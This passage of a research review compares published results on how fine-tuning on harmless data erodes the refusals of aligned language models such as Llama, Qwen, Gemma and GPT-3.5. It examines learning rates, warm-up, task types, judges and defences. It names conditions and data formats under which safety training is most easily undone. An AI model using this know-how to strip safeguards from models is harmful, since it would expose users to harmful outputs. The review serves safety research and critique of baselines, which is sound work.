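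The paper lists the untouched Llama-3 model's starting rate as 7.27% in one table and 6.36% in another, with a mean harmfulness score of 1.097 in both. A second test would probably have changed the score too, so one of the rates is more likely to be a mistake. Depending on which rate is correct, erosion on the summaries was either 0.9 points or exactly zero. That difference is only three requests and hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason for caution about the precision of such tables. Hsu and colleagues give no error bars or number of runs, although they answered yes to the question about statistical significance in their conference checklist.

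Hsu and colleagues explain that they left Llama-3 on Alpaca out of their table because ASR rose by only about 3% at "an appropriate learning rate", which they don't specify. If they mean percentage points, the rise is about ten extra successes in 330 requests. They add that a higher learning rate did reduce safety but also made the model so much less useful that ordinary customers would not choose it. This near-null result, reported only in the explanation, comes from the same dataset that produced 83.6 points of erosion in Llama-2-7b-Chat.

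### Does the 75.4% for Llama-3.1 contradict that?

Two years later, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different figure for a close relative of the same model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples raised its ASR from 6.20% to 75.40%.

The test was HEx-PHI, the current name for the 330 requests from the 2023 study. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the figures are averages over two seeds. The team trained every parameter for five epochs at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20, which makes just 25 weight updates. A second set of runs used LoRA with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. The team also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects on which random guessing would get about 25% right.

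| Model | Training | ASR before | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU: before, 100, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Full | 6.20% | 75.40% | 71.20% | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 6.20% | 2.40% | 44.80% | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full | 7.27% | 63.60% | 57.88% | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 7.27% | 4.50% | 9.09% | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 |

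The large numbers do not depend on one particular sample of Alpaca examples. Another table in the same paper gives 76.20% for Llama-3.1 after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly gave 66.90% for Llama-3.1 and 73.60% for Qwen2.5.

The 75.40% and the missing *Safe LoRA* result do not really conflict. Hsu and colleagues used LoRA, and when Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 examples, ASR fell by 3.8 points. The full-parameter run also damaged the model in the way Hsu and colleagues thought would deter customers. It lowered the MMLU score by nearly 14 points, and with 5,000 examples the score fell almost to chance level. A customer who checked the model's general ability would probably notice the decline.

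The LoRA result on 5,000 examples is harder to compare. ASR rose by 38.6 points while MMLU fell by only 3.3, so the model stayed useful but lost many of its refusals. *Safe LoRA* reports a rise of about 3 points on a dataset ten times as large. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain this gap, because a keyword list tends to count more answers as successes than a model judge does, which would raise the *Safe LoRA* figure. The models also differ (Llama-3 and Llama-3.1), and Guo and colleagues used a LoRA rank of 32 rather than 8. The learning rates may differ too, but one of them is missing, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.

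*SaLoRA* (2025) reports a third measurement. Its defence adds a fixed module that keeps LoRA updates from disturbing the features a model uses to recognise harmful requests. The unprotected baseline was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with plain LoRA on Alpaca for one epoch at the same learning rate as Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs. Harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with a LoRA rank of 16 and to 8.7% with a rank of 32. The requests came from AdvBench, where Qi and colleagues had also seen smaller increases than on their own list.

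Llama-3 models therefore become less safe after training on Alpaca in most of these runs, and the *Safe LoRA* figure is at the low end of the range. A Llama-3 model can apparently keep most of its refusals through Alpaca training, but a customer can't count on it.

### Baselines in three more defence papers

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training objective that keeps the opening words of a model's answers close to those of the aligned model. It uses the same requests as the 2023 study, which Qi also led, and likewise counts only answers graded 5. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a related defence that restricts changes to the model's confidence in words typical of refusals. The table compares the unprotected runs in both papers with those in *SaLoRA*. Where *SaLoRA* has two results, they are for ranks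 16 and 32.

| Paper | Model | Data | Before | After | Judge | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | SAMSum | 1.5% | 23.4% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | SQL queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SAMSum | 1.8% | 2.0% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
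| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SQL queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | GSM8K | 1.8% | 2.9% | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean of 3 |
| *SaLoRA* | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |
| | Llama-2-13b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |
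| | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Alpaca | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Commonsense questions | 0.0% | 7.8%, 5.8% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AG News | 7.0% | 8.0% | Llama Guard 3 | Single values |

Every Alpaca row shows a clear rise. *SaLoRA* also tests DoRA and PiSSA, two variants of LoRA that were not designed to protect safety, so those runs count as unprotected too. Three training methods, two ranks and four models give 24 Alpaca results, all above the starting rate. The Mistral rows are weaker evidence because that model started at 47.8%.

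The effect of rank is inconsistent. Rank 32 did more harm than rank 16 to Llama-2-7b-Chat with plain LoRA but less to the other three models. The test has only about 150 requests, so several of these gaps could be noise.

Only Qi, Panda and colleagues report a spread. It is 2.5 points for Llama-2-7b-Chat on SAMSum, far smaller than the 21.9 points of erosion. The spread is 0.2 to 0.3 points even for the untouched models, which had no new training to repeat, so some of the variation must come from the random sampling of answers.

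Gemma's safety again barely changed. *Safe LoRA* and the study by Qi, Panda and colleagues both trained a Gemma model on SAMSum and found a change of less than one point, while Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe in both. In the second study, Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which may have limited the erosion. But Gemma did learn from fine-tuning, since its accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled, from 28.5% to 63.3%.

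The AG News run shows no loss of safety. The table gives only HarmBench results, but the paper also uses two other tests, on which the rate fell slightly, from 1.60% to 1.28% on StrongREJECT and from 3.00% to 2.50% on JailbreakBench. The rounding suggests that each change amounts to one or two requests. With 5% harmful data, the HarmBench rate rose to 93%, so the test could detect a loss of safety. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* nevertheless credits its defence with reducing "latent safety risks" from fine-tuning itself, because the defended model scored 0.96% on StrongREJECT after clean training. The unprotected model had already improved on the original, and the defence's further gain appears to be a single request.

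*Booster* left open whether fine-tuning on clean GSM8K erodes safety. In released chat models it seems to do so only a little, by 1.8 points in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 1.1 in Gemma. AG News, like SST-2, has very short answers, and fine-tuning on it also left safety unchanged. The choice of task may therefore account for much of the null results on SST-2, which need not mean that laboratory-aligned models are unusually robust.

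Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can still erode safety. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat to summarise conversations or write database queries substantially damaged its safety.

### Damage in the first ten updates

Fine-tuning on a set of database queries can make a chat model more willing to help with fraud. Qi, Panda and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the first few words of each answer. Alignment teaches the model to open its replies to ordinary requests with a set phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in a task dataset usually begin with the answer itself. Fine-tuning therefore has the strongest effect on the opening words, where the model's predictions differ most from the data, and this may also disturb the openings it uses for refusals.

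Nearly all the safety erosion happened before the model could have learned much of the task. Ten updates on the SQL data took Llama-2-7b-Chat from 1.5% to 13.6%, and a full run of more than 600 updates ended at 14.9%. On SAMSum, the figure was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end. Guo and colleagues reached their 75.40% after only 25 updates.

Qi, Panda and colleagues then repeated the unprotected runs with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its full value over the first ten updates.

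| Data | Starting rate | No warm-up | Ten-update warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Performance on the three tasks was practically the same with and without warm-up. Warm-up is a routine training option, not a safety measure, so both columns count as unprotected baselines. Erosion on SAMSum was 21.9 points in one and 2.3 in the other, so a paper that reported only the second would look like a failed replication.

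The opening-words account doesn't explain everything. GSM8K solutions also begin without a greeting, yet fine-tuning on them did little harm even without warm-up. A different kind of experiment by Guo and colleagues does support the account. They examined the internal activity of a version of Llama-3.1 that they had trained further on 10,000 refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the signal for refusing was still present in the middle layers, but it was now weaker than the signal for complying. Copying the final layer's activity at the start of the answer from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

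Forcing the damaged model to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" had a similar effect, cutting its ASR from 59.60% to 2.12% with no retraining. This is weaker evidence than the copying experiment, because a model that has already apologised will often go on to refuse anyway. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on harmless data mostly overrides refusals without removing the model's knowledge of what to refuse.

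### Sixteen runs with one recipe

Papers are hard to compare because the model, data, training settings and judge all differ at once. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using one recipe throughout in *SafeTune*, a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. They trained four instruction-tuned models for a single epoch with plain LoRA on harmless data from up to five fields, then measured how often each model refused, averaged over seven safety tests. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points, so negative numbers mean erosion.

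| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Fifteen of the sixteen runs lowered the refusal rate, and the other left it unchanged. Fine-tuning on Dolly seriously damaged safety in all four models, including a Gemma model, so the earlier null results for Gemma on narrow tasks don't show that the whole family resists erosion. Fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to any of the models, in line with the GSM8K results above.

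Fine-tuning on code gave unusual results. The same recipe cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6% but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. Neither the dataset nor the model alone is enough to predict the outcome. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should measure each fine-tuned model separately, which seems right.

The recipe includes a short warm-up and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate in *SaLoRA*. Safety still fell sharply with these cautious settings, so the near-complete protection that warm-up gave Llama-2-7b-Chat may not extend to other models and data.

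The exact sizes may be imprecise because each figure comes from one run with one seed. A refusal rate is also not quite the reverse of a harmful-answer rate, since a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful. Finally, the average hides differences between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench.

A case study in the same paper shows how a general test can miss a specific problem. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On requests designed to elicit unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, which they call a collapse. The percentages fit a test of 24 requests, in which case refusals fell from two to none. The rise in answers citing characteristics such as sex or religion is better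 evidence. It went from 66.7% to 95.8%, or from 16 answers to 23 if there were 24 requests.

By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that includes its own experiments, reports that a 3B Llama instruct model refused 82% of harmful requests before harmless training with standard LoRA and 95% afterwards. A provider's added protections could explain the similar GPT-4o-mini result from Fraser and colleagues, but not this one. When 5% of the training data was harmful, refusals fell to between 4% and 6%, so the measurement method could detect damage.

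The choice of harmless examples may explain some of these reversals. *DataShield* (2026) describes a filter that ranks harmless examples by how much they are likely to weaken safety. Random samples made the Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models less safe, but the 1,000 examples with the lowest risk scores left them safer than before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found a smaller benefit from selection. They used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to conflict with safety, and Llama-3.1 still reached 52.70% with one method and 66.67% with the other, compared with 76.20% for random examples.

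### A starting rate of zero does not mean durable safety

A low starting rate is a poor guide to how easily a model will lose its refusals. *LoX* (2025), which proposes strengthening the weight changes made during alignment, shows this most clearly. The team aligned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B itself, using public data on human preferences, so its models are not released chat models. All of them started at 0% on 100 AdvBench requests, as judged by a GPT model.

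| Model | Alignment examples | After GSM8K | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | not reported |

The two Llama models looked equally safe before fine-tuning, but the one with less alignment training lost more than twice as much safety on Alpaca and over four times as much on GSM8K. With more alignment data, Mistral kept more of its safety on Alpaca but apparently less on GSM8K, though with 100 requests a ten-point gap could be due to chance. A model aligned in a laboratory can also lose much of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, as these runs show, so the null results in *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* do not extend to laboratory-aligned models in general.

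The *LoX* figures also vary between experiments. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives 33% and 15% for the two Llama models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while the table gives 47% and 11%.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they added safety training to a released model. Another 256 safety examples brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct down from 6.20% to 0%. After full-parameter training on 100 Alpaca examples, the model with the extra safety training reached 85.70%, ten points higher than the one without it. A version trained on 10,000 refusals instead of the 256 examples also started at 0% and ended at 59.60%.

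## What happens in safety-data mixing papers when no safety data is added?

When no safety data is added, harmless fine-tuning makes most aligned models less safe, although training on a single narrow task sometimes leaves their safety unchanged. Safety-data mixing adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's examples, so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the new task. Papers on this defence usually compare several amounts of safety data, and the run with none is the unprotected baseline.

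Two of the best-known baselines without safety data add no evidence of erosion. One, the 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the mixing experiment by Qi and colleagues, repeats their Alpaca result. The other comes from the paper that supplied their safety data.

### Starting from an unaligned LLaMA

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the questions into instructions and to write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained LLaMA 7B on each mixture with LoRA. When the researchers checked answers to the first 50 malicious instructions by hand, they found that the model trained without safety data had given unsafe answers to 44.

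That is 88%, far above anything Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca, but it isn't erosion, because the original LLaMA had no safety training. Bianchi and colleagues don't claim that it is. They argue that training a model only to be helpful produces an unsafe model. Later papers sometimes confuse this with erosion. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, list the LLaMA study beside Qi and colleagues as evidence that harmless data compromises safety.

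Training data may include safety examples even when researchers add none. Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model that other researchers had trained on volunteers' conversations from the Open Assistant project. It gave only 24 unsafe answers out of 50. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the conversations already contained some refusals.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached, which developers then train on conversations about pictures. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, a safety dataset for such models, and mixed it into the training data of LLaVA-v1.5. Their baseline without VLGuard is LLaVA-v1.5 itself. To measure how LLaVA's training had affected text safety, they sent the same text-only requests to LLaVA and to Vicuna-v1.5, the chat model it was built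 on. They judged the responses using a list of refusal phrases.

LLaVA as released doesn't test benign fine-tuning, because its training data included harmful examples. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 247 of them, including sexual material and references to drug abuse. Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples and retrained the models, and only the retrained versions meet the requirement that the data contain nothing harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models didn't refuse, from AdvBench and from the unsafe half of XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar.

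| Model | Training | AdvBench, before → after | XSTest, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full | 3.28% → 5.77% | 9.5% → 22.5% |
| 7B | LoRA | 3.28% → 5.96% | 9.5% → 21.5% |
| 13B | Full | 0.38% → 1.73% | 5.5% → 6.5% |
| 13B | LoRA | 0.38% → 0.96% | 5.5% → 10.5% |

Every rate went up. Vicuna's starting rates are low enough for it to count as aligned, so these results are replications, but several of the increases are tiny. The 13B LoRA model's rise on AdvBench is about three requests. Zong and colleagues call the cleaned models' rates "substantially higher" than Vicuna's, which is fair for the 7B models on XSTest but too strong for the 13B models. The 13B models did rise by more than 13 points when each request also told them to begin with "Absolutely, here's", but that instruction already worked on Vicuna about half the time.

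Removing the flagged examples, which made up well under 0.1% of the data, lowered the 7B LoRA model's AdvBench rate from 10.62% to 5.96%, eliminating more than half of its apparent erosion. Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so benign data may not explain all of the remaining rise. But LLaVA's training data also includes people's saved chats with ChatGPT, which contain some refusals and may have protected the model a little.

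MiniGPT-v2, which started from Llama-2-7b-Chat, had the largest rise on plain AdvBench requests, from 0% to 19.04%. This doesn't count as a replication here, because the model's training data also contained unsafe examples and the researchers retrained only LLaVA on cleaned data.

### Can a customer erode safety with a narrow task?

Alpaca and Dolly cover a wide range of instructions, but many customers want a model for one task, such as marking answers right or wrong. Eiras and colleagues studied this kind of single-task training and concluded that benign users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

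In one safety-data mixing paper, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat in eight separate runs without adding safety data. They used seven datasets, one of them in two formats, covering true-or-false questions, school mathematics, sentence completion and multiple-choice exams. They tested each model on HarmI, the harmful instructions from AdvBench, and on HarmQ, a set of 100 harmful questions. A classifier from the HarmBench project classified 0% of the original model's answers as harmful on HarmI and 19% on HarmQ. After fine-tuning, the rate was still 0% on HarmI in all eight runs and between 14% and 18% on HarmQ.

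Two single-task checks gave similar results. After training on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama-3 8B stayed at 0% on HarmI and fell from 17% to 0% on HarmQ. GPT-3.5 rose from 0% to 0.19% on HarmI, or one answer in 520.

The test could detect damage. When the team rewrote PIQA questions as commands with full-sentence answers, Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 64.42% on HarmI after training on 1% of the dataset. They designed this format as an attack, so the run isn't a benign baseline, but the subject matter was as harmless as before. Eiras and colleagues argue that an honest customer would choose the usual format because it gives better accuracy (81.2% on PIQA, against 75.7% for the rewritten version). That is reasonable for quiz-like tasks, but a customer building an assistant might write the data as commands and full answers from the start.

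The comparison with the 2023 study is also weaker than it looks. Eiras and colleagues compare their zeros on HarmI with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Alpaca and Dolly, and say that the conditions were the same, but those two figures come from full-parameter training and a different list of 330 requests. On AdvBench, Qi and colleagues' Alpaca model scored only 5.2%, by a keyword count. Eiras and colleagues also took their learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ from the 2023 study but trained with LoRA, for which Qi and colleagues had used a rate five times higher.

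### A tenfold higher learning rate

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) disputed the conclusion. DataRx is a method for choosing which safety examples to mix in, and its unprotected baseline is trained on the customer's task alone. The two studies share three tasks, so it is possible to compare how well the models learned them.

| | Eiras and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
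| Main models | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| Training | LoRA, one epoch | LoRA, one epoch |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴, with 2×10⁻⁵ for comparison |
| Harmful requests | HarmI, HarmQ | HarmBench, DirectHarm4, HEx-PHI |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
| Accuracy on HellaSwag | 93.6% | 92.7% to 93.5% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 30.0% | 54.4% to 76.8% |
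| Accuracy on WinoGrande | 52.0% | 83.0% to 85.1% |

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on seven tasks at both learning rates. They report that all three models lost substantially more safety at the higher rate, on most tasks. The higher rate also generally gave better accuracy, so a customer who tunes the learning rate for performance may well choose the more damaging one.

On WinoGrande, the model of Eiras and colleagues scored 50.9% before training and 52.0% after. Each question has two options, so both scores are close to guessing. The model had learned almost nothing, so its unchanged safety is unsurprising. Their HellaSwag run is much better evidence that fine-tuning can leave safety intact, because accuracy rose from 26.9% to 93.6% at the low learning rate while HarmI stayed at zero.

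At the higher rate, the unprotected models gave these percentages of unsafe answers, averaged over the three lists of requests:

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30.96 | 15.63 | 90.27 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 15.51 | 21.11 | 84.25 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 21.43 | 20.51 | 75.59 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 16.47 | 21.09 | 77.12 |
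| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 14.87 | 17.51 | 74.55 |
| Magicoder (code) | 28.48 | 20.67 | 81.92 |
| DocBlocks (translation) | 13.96 | 16.89 | 67.53 |
| Mean | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |

The starting rates on DirectHarm4 were 12.75% for Llama, 9.5% for Qwen and 65.5% for Mistral. Subtracting these from the averages in the table would mix different tests, because they cover DirectHarm4 alone. For Qwen, other papers supply the missing starting rates: 7.0% on HarmBench in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* and 7.27% on HEx-PHI from Guo and colleagues. The three rates average about 8%, which would put Qwen's mean erosion near 11 points, though this is only a rough guide because the figures come from different set-ups. Mistral is a poor candidate for a replication, despite having the highest rates in the table, because it failed 65.5% of DirectHarm4 before training.

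Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that "benign users are likely to accidentally generate harmful models", but they conclude only that this can happen when the model was weakly aligned to begin with or the learning rate was too high. The narrower claim fits the evidence better and is much less open to dispute. They themselves suggest that the earlier null results came from a safer model and a low learning rate.

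The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Seth and colleagues also used LoRA at 2×10⁻⁵, and training on code still cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B by 64.5 points. The tasks also differ. Most of Eiras and colleagues' datasets have very short answers, and none involves writing code or summarising text, the kinds of narrow task that did the most damage in the chat-model baselines. "Task-specific fine-tuning" is therefore probably too broad a category to draw one conclusion about.

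It now seems less certain that school mathematics is the safest narrow task. The study by Qi, Panda and colleagues found increases of less than two points, but GSM8K produced the highest rate for Llama-3 in the table above. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that preserves a model's internal refusal features, also reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K.

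In DataRx, adding 1% of randomly chosen BeaverTails examples raised Llama-3's mean rate from 20.24% to 59.23%, while adding the same amount from another safety dataset, Aegis, lowered it to 7.50%. The run without safety data was therefore much safer than the run with BeaverTails data. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples. One BeaverTails "safety" example answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food by starting to explain how. This fits the suspicion that the BeaverTails answers used to align the models in *Vaccine* and *Lisa* did little to teach refusal.

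### When training stops, and when answers shrink to a letter

Both sides of the dispute trained for a single epoch in their main experiments, which may have affected their results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen3 chat models with LoRA for five epochs on mathematics, science and reading tasks. They tested safety after each epoch with 1,840 harmful requests. Harm generally rose over the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average.

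Accuracy was generally highest after the last epoch, so a customer would probably keep that version. The one-epoch results in DataRx may come from close to the worst point, and a longer run could have supported the opposite conclusion. The results aren't wrong, though, because training for one epoch is common enough among customers. Eiras and colleagues tried more epochs on PIQA and found harm stayed at a similar level.

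Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a fault in Llama Guard, the judge that DataRx uses. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The classifier in *Vaccine* had treated such answers as harmless, so they can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers depending on the judge.

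HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA are multiple-choice tasks, so the rates DataRx reports after training on them may be too high. This can't explain the main result for Llama-3, because its two highest rates followed training on mathematics and code, where answers are longer. The Qwen figures are less reliable, because training on HellaSwag and WinoGrande produced some of Qwen's higher rates, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw large swings of this kind in both of their Qwen models.

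### Three harmless tasks in a row

Customers may also fine-tune the same model more than once. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained chat models on three tasks in succession. Their defence, replay, mixes 500 stored examples into each task's 5,000. Most of the stored examples are harmful requests with refusals, and the rest are harmless requests with helpful answers. For the unprotected baseline, they trained on the task data alone.

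The tasks were completing Python code, summarising German news articles and answering school science questions. None teaches the model to help with anything harmful, so the data count as benign, although the paper describes no scan for unsafe examples like the one that found 247 in LLaVA's data. The team used LoRA and trained for three epochs per task at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. The HarmBench classifier then judged answers to 240 HarmBench requests.

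In the main comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 5.8% to 38.3% and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 52.1% to 69.6%. Each final figure is an average over three task orders with one seed. Two of the three end with the science questions, and orders ending that way did the most damage, so the paper's averages over all six possible orders are fairer.

| Model | Before | After code only | After summaries only | After science only | After all three: mean of six orders (range) |
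|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 30.4% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 33.5% (19.6% to 52.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 68.7% (57.9% to 76.2%) |

All twelve sequences ended above the starting rate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, and Llama's final rate had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. The order of the tasks mattered far more than the seed. In a smaller check, Gemma-2-9B-IT's rate also rose, but by less, from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six orders.

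The single-task columns are closest to the 2023 experiment. Orders that begin with the same task have identical first-stage results and presumably share a run, so each model has only three such runs. Training Llama on code or on summaries added more than 20 points, while training it on science questions added 4.6, which agrees with the other evidence on narrow tasks. Llama's results are much stronger evidence of erosion than Mistral's, because Mistral already complied with about half of the requests.

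But the science questions did far more harm when they came last, with Llama's rate averaging 47.7%, compared with 10.4% when they came first. A task that does little damage to a freshly released chat model may do much more to one that has already been fine-tuned. Null results such as those of Eiras and colleagues don't cover that case.

Their choice of requests may also have contributed to the null result. HarmI's requests come from AdvBench, where Llama's average rise over the six orders was only 11.6 points, compared with 27.7 on HarmBench.

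Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary. Before training, Llama-3 refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training on the three tasks, it refused 11.1%, averaged over the three task orders in the main comparison. The cleaned LLaVA models likewise accepted more of XSTest's harmless requests than Vicuna had. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make these models less inclined to refuse requests in general, whether harmful or harmless.

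## How far apart are the numbers when they are set side by side?

In the results below, harmless fine-tuning changed the rate of harmful answers by anywhere from −13 to +86 percentage points.

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that trains a model without a safety prompt and adds one when people use it. Their unprotected baselines follow the usual practice of keeping the same prompt template for training and testing. To measure harm, they wrote DirectHarm4, a list of 400 requests from four categories that often produce high rates of harmful answers after fine-tuning. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 graded it 5. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K raised its harmful-answer rate by 8.3 to 41.7 points, depending on the template. Qi, Panda and colleagues had found a rise of only 1.8 points with the same mathematics problems.

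The table lists the 2023 results first, for comparison, and then the baselines that qualify as replications. A baseline qualifies only if its model answered no more than 35% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. That limit is lenient, but it excludes Mistral's own instruct models, which started at 47.8% or higher. Where a paper used several lists of requests, the table gives results for the one its argument relies on most. Semicolons separate results in the order of the datasets or settings named, and an empty cell means no matching figure is available. The last column gives the number of training seeds.

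| Source | Model | Data | Test requests | Judge | Start (%) | After (%) | Erosion (points) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (original) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca; Dolly; LLaVA-Instruct | HEx-PHI | GPT-4, grade 5 | 0.3; 0.6; 0 | 16.1; 12.1; 18.8 | 15.8; 11.5; 18.8 | |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca; Dolly | HEx-PHI | GPT-4, grade 5 | 5.5; 4.5 | 31.8; 23.9 | 26.3; 19.4 | |
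| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca; SAMSum | HEx-PHI | Keywords | 3.0 | 86.7; 9.7 | 83.6; 6.7 | |
| | Llama-3-8B | SAMSum | HEx-PHI | Keywords | 6.4 or 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.9 or 0 | |
| | Gemma | SAMSum | HEx-PHI | Keywords | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GSM8K, five templates | DirectHarm4 | GPT-4, grade 5 | 11.8; 16.3; 2.8; 4.8; 0 | 40.1; 57.5; 11.0; 46.4; 18.1 | 28.3; 41.3; 8.3; 41.7; 18.1 | 3 |
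| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | OpenOrca (general instructions), three templates | DirectHarm4 | GPT-4, grade 5 | 2.8; 4.8; 0.8 | 36.3; 44.8; 21.5 | 33.5; 40.0; 20.8 | 1 |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | ChatDoctor (medical questions), three templates | DirectHarm4 | GPT-4, grade 5 | 4.5; 3.9; 1.1 | 3.1; 3.1; 3.8 | −1.5; −0.8; 2.7 | |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K, three templates | DirectHarm4 | GPT-4, grade 5 | 27.3; 9.8; 0.8 | 22.8; 24.3; 27.0 | −4.5; 14.5; 26.3 | |
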